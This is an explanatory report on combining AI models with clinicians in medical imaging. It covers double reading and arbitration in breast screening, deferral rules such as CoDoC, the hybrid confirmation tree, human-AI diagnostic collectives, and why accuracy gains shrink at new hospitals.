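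The advantage of deciding together is less certain than it looks in the table. The difference of four percentage points is two X-rays out of 50. The radiologists were also seeing each image for the second time in the live session, whereas the vote and the average used only their first readings, so some of the improvement might have come from looking twice. Some of the researchers worked for Unanimous AI, the company behind the platform.

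Readers on the platform also don't discuss cases with each other. Wolf and colleagues argue against open discussion because it takes specialists' time and invites groupthink, in which members settle on a shared answer too early. Deroy and Bahrami (2026) review the evidence on both pooling and deliberation in *Collective intelligence in clinical medicine* and argue instead that deliberation should remain central to managing uncertainty. In a discussion, unlike a vote, a radiologist who has seen the distortion can point it out to the others. Wolf and colleagues' data contained no discussions, so they can't show whether this benefit outweighs the pressure to agree.

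### What a second reader adds in practice

Screening programmes provide data on many more cases, but for groups of only two or three readers. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) gives the counts for the English analysis described in the first section, which covered a year of records from 33 centres. First readers flagged 47.6 women per 1,000, and first and second readers together flagged 61.9. Arbitration then reduced the number recalled to 40.8 per 1,000.

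The second reader alone flagged 627 of the 7,055 cancers the centres found, or about one in 11. By subtraction, recalling every woman the first reader flagged would have found 8.0 cancers and caused 39.6 false alarms per 1,000 women. Double reading with arbitration found 8.8 cancers and caused 32.1 false alarms per 1,000. Each extra cancer took about 1,280 second readings, close to the Dutch figure in the first section.

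The comparison slightly favours double reading. If arbitrators wrongly dismissed a cancer that only the first reader had flagged, the records would not count it as found, although a first reader working alone would have caught it. Radiologists may also read differently when they know a colleague will check their work, as *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* notes about its own Dutch data.

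In that Dutch region, which had no arbitration, 13% of the second reader's additional recalls turned out to be cancer, compared with 21% of the first reader's recalls. A screening examination cost €66 in 2014, and less than 10% of that paid for radiologists. The second readings needed to find one more cancer therefore cost roughly €4,000 or less, excluding the cost of investigating the extra false alarms.

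In the Dutch data, two readers' errors also overlapped strongly, even though neither saw the other's opinion. Within about two years, doctors had diagnosed 866 cancers among the screened women. The first reader had flagged 616 of them, or 71%, and missed 250. A second reader with the same sensitivity and independent errors would have caught about 178 of those 250, but the actual second readers caught 82. Many of the 168 cancers that both readers missed were probably invisible on the mammogram or had not yet developed, so more readers would not have found them.

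### Why arbitration is economical

Arbitration by an independent third reader gives the same answer as a majority vote of three, because the third vote matters only when the first two readers disagree. Readers in England disagreed about roughly 35 of every 1,000 women, so arbitration takes about 2,035 readings per 1,000 women, instead of the 3,000 needed to read every case three times.

Real arbitrators are not fully independent, however. In Scotland, they see both earlier opinions. In the trial behind *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, 13 of the 46 English centres used a third reader and 33 used a consensus of two or more people, so live discussion is already common for disputed cases. Nuala Healy's group in Cambridge found that such consensus reviews reduced recalls without changing the number of cancers detected, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography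 make sense?*.

### When the second reader sees the first opinion

Arbitration works only if the second reader forms an independent view. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* compared 1,119,191 examinations in which the software either hid the first reader's opinion from the second reader or showed it. Among women attending their first screening, the second reader agreed with a decision to recall 69.8% of the time when the first opinion was hidden and 74.7% when it was visible. When the first reader had decided not to recall, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of these women either way.

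Seeing the first reader's opinion therefore made second readers more likely to recall women. Some women whom an independent second reader would have cleared went straight to further tests, without arbitration that might have spared them those tests. After arbitration, centres recalled 4.16% of women when the opinion was visible and 3.96% when it was hidden, with no clear difference in cancers found.

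Hiding the first reader's opinion from the second reader may not explain all of that gap. First readers also recalled fewer women where their opinion was hidden, and the software setting can't have influenced them in the same way, since they read first. Some centres may have been more cautious about recalls, but the difference in recalls persisted among the six centres that used both settings.

Independent reading seems to matter more where there is no arbitration. An earlier Dutch study, cited in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, found that double reading caught 83% of cancers when the second reader couldn't see the first reader's opinion and 76% when they could. Independent reading also led to more biopsies of harmless lesions.

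Seniority affects how much readers defer to each other. In 83,265 Scottish examinations by 11 readers, *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves and less often with less experienced ones. Pairs who agreed more sent fewer cases to arbitration but did not find measurably more or fewer cancers. The study could easily have missed a modest effect, because it had only 712 cancers spread over 81 pairs of readers and no data on cancers that appeared between screening rounds.

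## Is it better to defer to a group than to a single reader?

A group that outperforms a single reader across all images may not do so on the images a model defers. The closest direct evidence comes from British mammograms, where deferring to double reading worked better than deferring to one reader. But it required two to five times as many readings, and the model already provided part of the benefit of a second reader.

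### What changes when a group takes the deferred cases

The most obvious change is who decides the deferred images. If the cut-offs stay the same, any gain or loss comes from deferred images on which the group and the single reader would disagree.

But the best cut-offs change too, because a rule such as CoDoC compares the model with whoever takes the deferred cases. In the earlier example, the radiologist caught 10 cancers and recalled 100 healthy women among the 1,014 women who scored around 0.30, so a programme that counts a missed cancer as equal to 7.5 false alarms kept the model's answer. If a group would catch 11 of the cancers and recall only 50 healthy women, or about 4.5 false alarms per cancer, the same programme should defer these women.

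A better fallback doesn't always justify deferring more cases, because it also takes more readings. Double reading for these 1,014 women takes at least 2,028 readings. By the programme's weights, the benefit of the group's decisions is equivalent to avoiding about 32 false alarms (11 × 7.5 − 50). If the programme counts each reading as a fiftieth of a false alarm, the readings are equivalent to about 41 false alarms, which is more than the benefit, and it should go back to the model's answer.

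A group also makes the tuning data less noisy, which matters most when there are few past cancers. If a narrow band of scores contains 20 past cancers and a single reader catches 70% of such cancers in the long run, her rate on those 20 will typically differ from 70% by about 10 percentage points. For a group that catches 90%, the typical difference is about 7 points, so cut-offs fitted to the group's decisions should vary less from one tuning set to the next. Group decisions also reduce the effect of any one reader's habits, such as recalling every woman with an old scar.

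Researchers could separate these effects by first swapping the readers while keeping the cut-offs fixed, then refitting the cut-offs, then refitting them again on less noisy data. Neither CoDoC's developers nor the researchers who trained routers on chest X-rays, tissue images and eye photographs did this or compared groups of different sizes on the same deferred images. CoDoC's comparison of one reader with double reading comes closest, but it changes all of these factors at once.

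### Deferred images may mislead everyone

The benefit of a vote depends on the mix of easy and hard images. In the previous section's example, a vote of three readers adds 7.2 percentage points on the easy images and loses 4.8 on the hard ones. One image in five was hard there, but a deferral rule may send clinicians a much higher share of hard images:

| Hard images among those deferred | One reader right | Three readers voting right |
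|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.0% | 84.8% |
| 40% | 70.0% | 72.4% |
| 60% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 80% | 50.0% | 47.6% |

How far this happens in practice depends on whether the images that confuse the model also confuse people, and there is some evidence that they do. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets in which people and an AI system had judged the same cases. Two of the datasets concern skin lesions, two concern colonoscopy, and the rest cover tasks such as spotting faked videos. In cases where one person and the AI disagreed, a second person who had answered independently was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person was right.

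Written cases show a similar pattern. In *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses*, Zöller, Kurvers and colleagues (2024) compared physicians with five language models. An individual physician's list included the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model missed.

These figures describe cases in which the model was wrong, and a deferral rule can't identify those in advance. Tuning the rule on the group's own decisions also gives some protection against deferring to a group that does worse than the model. The tuning data should show the scores at which this happens, and the rule will keep the model's answer there. The risk is greater when a designer takes a group's average accuracy from a published study and assumes that it applies to the deferred images.

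### One reader or two on British mammograms

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with both fallbacks on the same British records, which included 414 cancers. Deferred cases went either to the first reader or through the programme's double reading, with arbitration where needed. The counts per 1,000 women are calculated from the reported rates.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Readings per woman |
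|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 10.0 | 71 | 1 |
| Double reading alone | 67.6% | 96.1% | 10.8 | 38 | 2.1 |
| CoDoC and first reader, set to raise sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% | 11.6 | 81 | 0.34 |
| CoDoC and double reading, set to raise sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% | 11.4 | 48 | 0.7 |
| CoDoC and first reader, set to raise specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% | 10.3 | 34 | 0.15 |
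| CoDoC and double reading, set to raise specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% | 10.9 | 31 | 0.7 |

With the settings that raise specificity, deferring to double reading rather than a single reader found about 0.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and caused about four fewer false alarms.

With the settings that raise sensitivity, deferring to the first reader found slightly more cancers than deferring to double reading, but caused about 127 extra false alarms for each additional cancer found. Weighting sensitivity and specificity equally in this population makes a missed cancer as bad as about 61 false alarms, so double reading is still better overall on that weighting. A programme would favour the single reader only if it considered a missed cancer worse than about 127 false alarms.

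CoDoC improved less on double reading than on the first reader. Specificity fell by 1.0 point in both cases, but sensitivity rose by 9.9 points over the first reader and by only 3.4 points over double reading. This is probably because the second reader or the arbitrator had already caught some of the cancers that the first reader missed and the model would have caught. A hospital that uses single reading therefore has more to gain from deferral than one that already reads every case twice.

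The two fallbacks are harder to compare because their settings were not matched. One way to match them is to imagine a programme that randomly assigns 70% of women to the first-reader rule that raises specificity and 30% to the one that raises sensitivity. This mixture would have the same specificity as the more sensitive double-reading rule (95.1%) but a lower sensitivity (66.9% against 71.0%). A first-reader rule tuned for that specificity would probably do better than a random mixture, so the real difference is likely smaller than four points. The preprint includes no statistical test of one fallback against the other, and four points is only about 17 of the 414 cancers.

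Part of the difference comes from deferring more women, rather than from better decisions on the same images. The rule used 0.7 readings per woman, and a double-read case takes at least two readings and seldom three, so the rule deferred roughly a third of the women. With the first reader as fallback and the same aim of raising specificity, it deferred 15%. The theory predicts a larger deferral region when the fallback is stronger, and this growth accounted for much of the extra work.

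At these settings, the double-reading rule required about 550 more readings per 1,000 women than the first-reader rule, or roughly 900 for each extra cancer found. This is somewhat fewer than the 1,280 second readings per extra cancer in the English screening records. The comparison is rough because the British test also counted cancers that surfaced years later.

Dvijotham and colleagues also state that deferral to a single reader achieved "superior diagnostic accuracy" to historic double reading with 15% of one reader's workload. The table supports this only for plain accuracy, not in the sense that matters for screening. Specificity was 0.4 points higher, but sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, which is about 13 more missed cancers among the 414. That drop in sensitivity is within the preprint's wide five-point margin.

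The second readers in this test weren't independent either, because each reader in the British programme could see earlier readers' opinions. The double-reading results therefore come from clinicians working in sequence, and an independent second reader might have added more.

### The disputed 25%

The preprint's abstract reports 25% fewer false positives than double reading, but its detailed results show a reduction of about 21%. Specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, so the share of healthy women with a false positive fell from 3.9% to 3.1%. Allowing for rounding, the reduction is at most 23%.

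The preprint reports that recalls fell 15%, from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. This fits the smaller figure, because recalls include the women whose cancers were found, and their number hardly changed from about 11 per 1,000. Dividing the 0.8-point drop by the new false-alarm rate instead of the old one gives 26%, which may explain the discrepancy, but the preprint doesn't show the calculation. The reported 66% cut in workload does match the fall from 2.1 to 0.7 readings.

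### Calling a second clinician only when the first disagrees with the model

With double reading of every deferred image, many second readings go to cases the first reader already got right. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied an arrangement that needs fewer second readings. A clinician and a model judge each case independently. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second clinician decides if they don't.

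Let *h* be a clinician's chance of being right and *m* the model's, with independent errors. The procedure gives the right answer in three situations: the first clinician and the model are both right, only the first clinician is right and the second confirms it, or only the model is right and the second clinician confirms it. Adding up their chances gives:

accuracy = *hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*mh*

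If the clinicians and the model are each right 80% of the time, the tree is right 89.6% of the time, the same as a vote of three clinicians. The tree needs 1.32 readings per case, while the vote needs 2.32 even if the third clinician reads only when the first two disagree. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the tree's accuracy rises to 92.8% and the readings per case fall to 1.26. Under these assumptions, the tree beats the model alone until the model is right about 94% of the time, after which the clinicians overrule it too often.

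Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets, two of them on skin cancer, each with 100 images and about 150 human readers. In all six, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a vote of three people and used 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. The largest gain was on skin lesions photographed through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. The tree also beat groups of 15 people. The researchers had chosen the model's operating point to maximise the tree's accuracy, but the advantage remained when they chose that point on one part of the data and tested the tree on another.

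The tree was less accurate than the model alone on all six datasets. In practice, clinicians get some of the same images wrong, and they hold two of the three possible votes. When an image misleads most of them, they outvote a correct model. Clinicians in this arrangement therefore improve on other clinicians, but not necessarily on the model. The tree makes most sense where the law or hospital policy requires a person to approve every answer.

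Adjusting the model's operating point changes which errors the tree makes. If the model calls everything positive, the result is positive when either clinician says yes, and if it calls everything negative, both clinicians have to say yes. Settings in between allow trade-offs between these extremes that a simple vote of three doesn't. On each dataset, at least one setting gave both a higher true positive rate and a lower false positive rate than the vote.

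### How the tree compares with advice and deferral

Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, the tree was also more accurate than showing people the model's answer, by 4.45 percentage points on average (range 0.2 to 6.6). When the AI was right, people who had disagreed with it accepted its advice in only 34% of cases, whereas an independent second person sided with it in 71%. Agarwal and colleagues measured the same reluctance among radiologists to use a model's evidence.

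The comparison reverses when the AI is wrong. People who saw wrong advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, but the second person in the tree gave the right answer only 47% of the time. The tree did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. That advantage could disappear with a much weaker model, or at a hospital where a good model has deteriorated.

The benefit of a second reader also depends on how accurate that reader is. In five of the datasets, the researchers could rank people by how accurate they were without the AI. When a person from the weakest third had a tie-breaker from the strongest third, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points. A strong tie-breaker helped even the most accurate people, by 5.6 points. With a tie-breaker from the weakest third, the tree did one to three points worse than advice. A hospital with a few senior specialists might therefore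 do best to have them settle disagreements, which arose in only 22% to 49% of cases.

The tree and strict deferral should be compared using the same number of readings. Suppose a hospital has capacity for 1,300 readings of 1,000 images. One clinician could read every image, and a second could settle up to 300 disagreements between the first clinician and the model. Alternatively, the model could decide about 380 images alone, and the other 620 could go to double reading, at an average of 2.1 readings each.

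With the tree, a clinician looks at every image and can catch a confident mistake by the model. A score-based rule would never defer that image. But the tree needs at least one reading per image, whereas CoDoC needed 0.15 to 0.7. Neither Berger and colleagues nor Dvijotham and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same images with the same number of readings, so it is unclear which makes better use of the readings.

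### The model as one of two readers

Screening programmes can adopt the tree without changing their routine much, by replacing one reader with a model and keeping arbitration. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, using 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye from a hospital in Seoul. They looked for diabetic retinopathy, age-related macular degeneration (which damages central vision) and retinal vein occlusion (a blocked vein in the retina).

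Three retina specialists had labelled every image without seeing the software's answers. The researchers then reconstructed what each arrangement would have decided. In ordinary double reading, two specialists read each image and the third settled disagreements. In the alternative, the software and one specialist read each image and a second specialist settled disagreements. The ranges in the table cover the three pairs of specialists who could work with the software.

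| | Specialists only | Software and specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration: sensitivity | 84.5% | 84.2–95.0% |
| Macular degeneration: specificity | 100.0% | 97.8–99.7% |
| Diabetic retinopathy: sensitivity | 97.4% | 95.9–96.8% |
| Diabetic retinopathy: specificity | 99.9% | 99.9–100.0% |
| Vein occlusion: sensitivity | 98.2% | 98.5–99.4% |
| Vein occlusion: specificity | 100.0% | 100.0% |
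| Human readings per image | 2.00–2.10 | 1.02–1.11 |

The software roughly halved the number of readings. Accuracy hardly changed for diabetic retinopathy and vein occlusion. Sensitivity for diabetic retinopathy was slightly lower with all three pairs, which detected three to eight fewer of the 538 affected images. The differences weren't statistically significant, but that doesn't prove they were zero.

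For macular degeneration, the result depended on which specialists worked with the software. The best pair found about 100 more of the 949 affected images than the specialists did alone, but added about 125 false alarms. The weakest pair found no more than the specialists alone.

Most of this is explained by how readily each specialist called the disease present. It was present in 14.2% of the images, but one specialist called only 7.8% positive and another 17.4%. The weakest pair left out the specialist who called the disease most often. When the model found a subtle case, specialists who were reluctant to call the disease tended to overrule it. Two readers who share that reluctance can therefore lose the model's extra sensitivity, even if both are experienced.

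Arbitration corrected the software's false alarms much better than its misses. For macular degeneration, the specialists removed 64% to 94% of the 358 false alarms but recovered only 3% to 30% of the 67 missed cases. This is partly because the voting rule required both specialists to call an image positive to overturn a negative result from the software. The specialist who called 7.8% of images positive can have caught at most 55% of the affected ones, and many pairs of readings therefore could not correct a miss.

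These results probably favour the specialists, because their labels, unlike the software's, helped form the reference standard. However, the researchers excluded images that a senior ophthalmologist could not classify, 131 of them for macular degeneration, and a group's advantage is most in doubt on those images. Two of the four authors work for VUNO, which makes the software.

In one study of knee scans, readers' individual accuracy was a poor guide to their accuracy in combination. *Studying human-AI collaboration protocols* (Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza, 2021) combined pairs of radiologists with a model on 427 MRI cases. The ten radiologists averaged 80.8% accuracy and the model reached 81.7%. With the model as second reader and another radiologist settling disagreements, accuracy rose to 87.7%. A stronger model working alone reached 84.5%.

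The stronger model had a sensitivity of 94.8% and a specificity of 76.3%, while the combination had 83.0% and 91.5%. The combination was more accurate because it raised fewer false alarms, but it missed many more injuries. Part of the difference may reflect the stronger model's operating point. The trade-off reversed in a version where the weaker model decided every case that the first radiologist had called normal, which raised the combination's sensitivity to 95.2% and lowered its specificity to 70.0%.

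Cabitza and colleagues also tested a rule that followed the more confident of the first two readers and used a third reader only when the two were equally confident. Its accuracy was 82.4%, more than five points below the majority vote, so on these scans an independent third opinion was more useful than the first two readers' confidence.

### Pooling everyone's answers

Collecting answers from several clinicians and the model on every case, then combining them, takes the most resources of any option. Zöller and colleagues did this for 2,133 written cases, using 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians along with answers from five language models that are now well out of date, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They gave more weight to diagnoses near the top of a list and to models that had done well on a separate set of cases.

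Groups that combined physicians and models were more accurate than physicians alone or models alone. When the researchers held the total number of contributors fixed, replacing one physician in a group with either of the two best models improved the result. This comparison is close to the choice a hospital faces between adding another clinician and adding a model. Adding even the weakest model, which did worse than the average physician, generally helped a group a little.

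The gain from using a group may not carry over to screening images. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, it holds particularly for open-ended questions with many possible solutions, rather than yes-or-no decisions. One reason is that wrong answers about a written case are spread across many diagnoses, while right answers agree. On a mammogram, everyone who misses a cancer gives the same answer, "normal", so wrong votes add up as easily as right ones.

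A system can also choose whose answers to count. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, Paat and Shen (2025) use a model to produce a short list of possible labels for each image. They calibrate the list on past cases to include the right label a chosen share of the time, such as 95%. The system then combines, typically by majority vote, the answers of people whose first guess is on the list and whose past record makes that guess credible. In simulations with recorded answers to everyday photographs, this did better than choosing people at random, and using the whole team was not always best.

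The method improves the group's answer but doesn't save any readings, because everyone must make a first guess. It also helps less with yes-or-no questions. The list then contains either one answer, in which case the model has in effect decided, or both, in which case the group decides without any help from the list. This is equivalent to ordinary deferral to a group.

### When the rule expects a group but one clinician is on duty

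A hospital may tune its rule on group decisions but have only one radiologist available at night. The rule still defers the women who scored around 0.30, because it was tuned on the group's results. The radiologist on duty finds 10 cancers among them, which the programme weights as equal to 75 false alarms, but she causes 100. The programme would have done better to keep the model's answer for these women, which would also have saved 1,014 readings.

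The opposite mismatch does less harm. If a rule built for one reader is used when a group is on duty, it leaves these women to the model when the group could have helped. The images it does defer still go to people who are usually at least as accurate as that one reader.

Pooled readings don't cause this problem when the tuning set contains one reading per image, drawn from many different radiologists. Such a set describes an average single reader, which suits a hospital with one radiologist on duty. Dvijotham and colleagues tested this by checking CoDoC on British readers whose decisions were not used in the tuning. Without a separate version for each reader, the rule improved every reader's sensitivity or specificity, with average gains of 5.4 and 0.9 points respectively. Some readers may still have got worse on one of the two measures.

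Designers can misjudge how well a single reader would perform when they merge several readings of the same image into one answer, as with the composite readers that Sun and colleagues built for Collab-CXR. If three of five radiologists flag a cancer, a majority vote records it as caught, but a radiologist chosen at random from those five would catch it only 60% of the time. Designers can avoid this error by counting the cancer as 0.6 caught and 0.4 missed, which describes one reader's performance while still using all five readings to reduce noise.

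A hospital that uses double reading by day and a single reader at night can fit two deferral rules from the same records, one to the final decisions and one to the first readers' opinions. CoDoC's British test used both kinds of decision for the same women, and switching between them requires no new images or changes to the model.

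## Why do accuracy gains often fail to carry over to a new hospital?

A deferral rule fitted at one hospital relies on assumptions about scanners, patients and readers, and some of them may be false at another. A hospital with years of its own records can instead fit a rule to its own readers, whether they work alone or in groups.

It helps to write the gain as a product:

gain over the model alone = share of cases deferred × (clinicians' accuracy on those cases − model's accuracy on those cases)

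In the second section's invented example, deferral rescued 60 of 1,000 cases and lost 20. Suppose the rule deferred 200 cases, or 20% of the total. Clinicians got 40 more of these right than the model would have, an advantage of 20 percentage points. Multiplying the share of cases deferred by this advantage gives the accuracy gain of 4 points. The same calculation gives the gain in sensitivity if it includes only patients with the disease, and the gain in specificity if it includes only patients without it.

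Hospitals that currently rely on clinicians will care more about the gain over the clinicians. This gain equals the share of cases the model keeps multiplied by the model's advantage on those cases. In the example, it is 80% × 8.75 points, or 7 points.

### Different readers, patients and definitions

Clinicians' accuracy varies between hospitals. If clinicians at the new hospital are 10 points more accurate than the model on the deferred cases, instead of 20, the gain halves. If they are 5 points less accurate than the model on those cases, the rule lowers overall accuracy by a point and still takes up their time.

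Whether a model is more accurate than a hospital's clinicians can depend on how experienced they are. *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, June 2026) compared 652 physicians with three models on skin lesions, including rare and unusual ones. According to EMJ's *Experts Outperform AI in Real-World Skin Cancer Detection*, dermatologists with more than 10 years' experience classified 74.2% of lesions correctly, and physicians with less than three years' experience 68.2%. The best model, PanDerm, got 72.2% right from images alone. A clinic staffed by the experts would therefore be 2 percentage points more accurate than PanDerm, and one staffed by the less experienced physicians 4 points less accurate. Both would be more than 11 points more accurate than the oldest model, which got 56.7% right. The study didn't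 test a deferral rule, and even the less experienced physicians might beat PanDerm on some kinds of lesion.

The comparison also depends on the task. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that the models did better than the physicians when the task was only to separate benign from malignant lesions. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.82, and their specificity was 94% to 97%, which implies a sensitivity of only about 70%. Physicians accepted more false alarms to avoid missing cancers, so a clinic with the same priorities might still want them to check the lesions a model classifies as benign.

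The gain can also shrink when clinicians at the two hospitals are equally accurate overall but misread different images. Suppose the second hospital's clinicians would misread 20 of the 60 rescued cases, as the model did, but make up for it on images the model keeps. The gain then falls from 4 points to 2.

Disease may be rarer at the new hospital. In the earlier example of women who scored around 0.30, deferral found 10 cancers and caused 100 false alarms. If cancer were half as common but looked the same, the radiologist would find 5 cancers with about the same 100 false alarms. A programme that counts a missed cancer as equal to 15 false alarms should defer these women at the first hospital, where there are 10 false alarms for each cancer found, but not at the second, where there are 20. A rule with fixed cut-offs still defers them at the second hospital.

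The mix of diseases can change too. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a skin model moves from telemedicine to photographs from other settings. The remedy in their title is to adjust for the new mix of conditions. The simplest such adjustment multiplies the model's odds for a disease by the disease's odds in the new population, divided by its odds in the old one. If a disease falls from 2% of patients to 1%, a predicted probability of 30% becomes about 17.5%. This assumes that the disease looks the same in both places.

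The length of follow-up can change the measured accuracy gain even when everyone's decisions stay the same. If follow-up is short, as with the New York mammograms in the third section, cancers that radiologists missed may be absent from the records, and a rule tuned on those records will defer too often.

Scanners can affect the performance of radiologists as well as models. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that cancer detection differed between machines within a single screening programme, even when radiologists worked without a model. The programme standardises how radiologists read, and the researchers have no clear explanation for the differences. They suggest that detector technology or radiation dose may affect image quality, but the study included few cancers, so chance may have contributed.

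### When the ranking holds but the cut-offs don't

A different scanner can make a deferral rule fail even when the model ranks patients as well as before. Suppose two hospitals each test 1,000 patients of the same kinds, but the model's scores are only 60% of their usual value on images from the second hospital's scanner.

| | Patients | With the disease | Scores at the first hospital | Scores at the second |
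|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear negatives | 700 | 7 | 0.05–0.20 | 0.03–0.12 |
| Uncertain | 200 | 80 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.24–0.36 |
| Clear positives | 100 | 95 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.51–0.57 |

The rule has an operating point of 0.50 and defers scores from 0.40 to 0.60. At the first hospital, this range contains exactly the 200 uncertain patients. The model would be right on 120 of them and clinicians are right on 160, so deferring them raises accuracy by 4 points. The clinicians catch 64 of the 80 patients with the disease.

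At the second hospital, the same region contains the 100 clear positives, so the share of cases deferred falls to 10%. We can suppose that clinicians and the model are equally accurate on these patients, so deferring them produces no gain. The rule leaves the uncertain patients to the model, which scores them all below 0.50, so all 80 with the disease get a normal result.

Standard checks would miss this. Every patient keeps the same place in the ranking, so the AUC is the same at both hospitals. The model's accuracy on its own is also 90.8% at both, because its extra misses among the uncertain patients are offset by an equal drop in false alarms. Moving the cut-offs to 0.24 and 0.36 and the operating point to 0.30 would restore the whole gain without changing the model.

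In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers set a model's operating points from historical data and then ran it on new patients at two breast-screening services. Its AUC was 0.98 both before and after the move, using comparable definitions of cancer. But in the first two weeks or so, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers adjusted the operating points, the model flagged 6.7% and 10%, still more than the human readers. The recall rate quickly showed that the old settings were wrong, but it isn't enough to confirm the new ones, because a higher operating point also misses more cancers.

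### The DREAM ensemble in Washington and Sweden

New cut-offs can't restore every lost gain, as the history of one mammography system shows. In 2016 and 2017, more than 1,100 people in 126 teams entered the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, an open competition to predict from a mammogram whether a woman would be diagnosed with breast cancer within 12 months. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) describes the results.

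The organisers used 144,231 examinations from Kaiser Permanente Washington, an American health provider, and kept 30% of them for the final test. Teams could not see these images. They submitted programs, which the organisers trained and tested on a secure server. The organisers ran a second test on 166,578 examinations from the Stockholm region, none of which were used in training.

No single model performed nearly as well as the radiologists. At the radiologists' sensitivity of 85.9% in Washington, the best model had a specificity of 66.3%, compared with 90.5% for the radiologists. Giving the models earlier mammograms and clinical information made almost no difference.

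The organisers then combined the leading teams' models into an ensemble, a formula that weighs several models' scores together. The ensemble did better, with a specificity of 76.1%, but still fell far short of the radiologists. A second version also used the radiologist's decision, entered as 1 for a recall and 0 otherwise. This version depends on the same complementarity as deferral, but it isn't deferral because a radiologist reads every mammogram.

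| | Washington, one radiologist | Sweden, first reader | Sweden, consensus of two readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at which they were compared | 85.9% | 77.1% | 83.9% |
| Specificity, radiologists alone | 90.5% | 96.7% | 98.5% |
| Specificity, radiologists and ensemble | 92.0% | 98.5% | 98.1% |

Combining the ensemble with one radiologist's reading removed about a sixth of the false alarms in Washington and more than half in Sweden. Schaffter and colleagues calculated that the same improvement across the United States would spare more than half a million women a year unnecessary tests.

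Combining the ensemble with the consensus of two Swedish readers did not improve on the consensus alone. Schaffter and colleagues suggest that the formula gave the consensus too little weight because it had learned from single radiologists' decisions. They expect a formula trained on consensus decisions to do better, but did not test one. Adding a second reader to the first also helped more than adding the ensemble. At the same specificity of 98.5%, the two readers' consensus caught 83.9% of cancers, while the first reader with the ensemble caught 77.1%.

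The gain over a single radiologist was absent among the oldest women in both countries and, in Washington, for ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts.

The best model had a higher AUC in Sweden (0.903) than in Washington (0.858), and the 20 models tested in both places ranked in almost the same order. Schaffter and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that their findings would generalise. But they also thought the Swedish cancers were easier to detect because women there waited longer between screenings, so Sweden may have been an easy second test. A similar ranking can also identify the best model without establishing how accurate it will be at a third hospital.

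### The same ensemble in Los Angeles

That third test came from Hsu, Hippe and colleagues (2022), in *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation*. They ran the ensemble on 37,317 examinations of 26,817 women at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The sample included extra cancers and false alarms, so the researchers reweighted the results to represent the full group of 121,753 screening examinations.

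At UCLA, the ensemble's AUC was 0.852, down from 0.895 in Washington and 0.923 in Sweden. At the UCLA radiologists' sensitivity of 82.6%, its specificity was 69.7%, compared with their 93.0%. Its specificity in Washington was 76.1%, even though it was measured at a higher sensitivity, which normally lowers specificity.

Combining the model with the radiologist's decision gave a specificity of 92.5%, 0.5 percentage points below the radiologist alone. At equal specificity, sensitivity was 81.3%, 1.3 points below the radiologist. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the combination did not reproduce the gain found in Washington and Sweden.

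The AUC alone would not have shown this, because the combination scored 0.935 at UCLA, close to its 0.942 at both earlier sites. AUC covers all possible operating points, including many that no screening programme would use, so it can barely change when specificity falls by a point or two. In Washington, the whole benefit was only 1.5 points.

Hsu and colleagues chose the operating points on the UCLA data itself, with the outcomes known, so moving the cut-off couldn't have restored the gain. It would have in the invented scanner example, but here the models had become worse at ranking patients.

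Equipment is an unlikely explanation, because all the UCLA machines were made by Hologic and the researchers describe the equipment at the earlier sites as similar. But the women in Washington and Sweden were mostly White, while about 40% of UCLA examinations with recorded race or ethnicity were of women from other groups.

The largest gap was among women who had already had breast cancer. The combination caught 59.6% of their new cancers at 80.3% specificity, while the radiologist caught 85.0% at 94.5% specificity. Hsu and colleagues point out that the public image collections used to train most of the models usually exclude these women, and that surgical scars can look like cancer.

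Among Hispanic women, specificity was 89.4% for the combination and 92.6% for the radiologist. This smaller difference is less certain because the researchers compared many groups and called the analysis exploratory. Sensitivity was about 17 points lower in dense breasts for both the radiologist and the combination, so density alone doesn't explain why the gain disappeared.

Of the examinations with a recorded history, 6.1% were of women with a previous cancer. If the share is the same across all examinations, excluding these women would put the combination's specificity at about 93.3% and the radiologist's at 92.9%. They could therefore explain the half-point shortfall, but not most of the missing gain. Clinics usually know who has had breast cancer, so a deferral rule could send all of these women straight to a radiologist.

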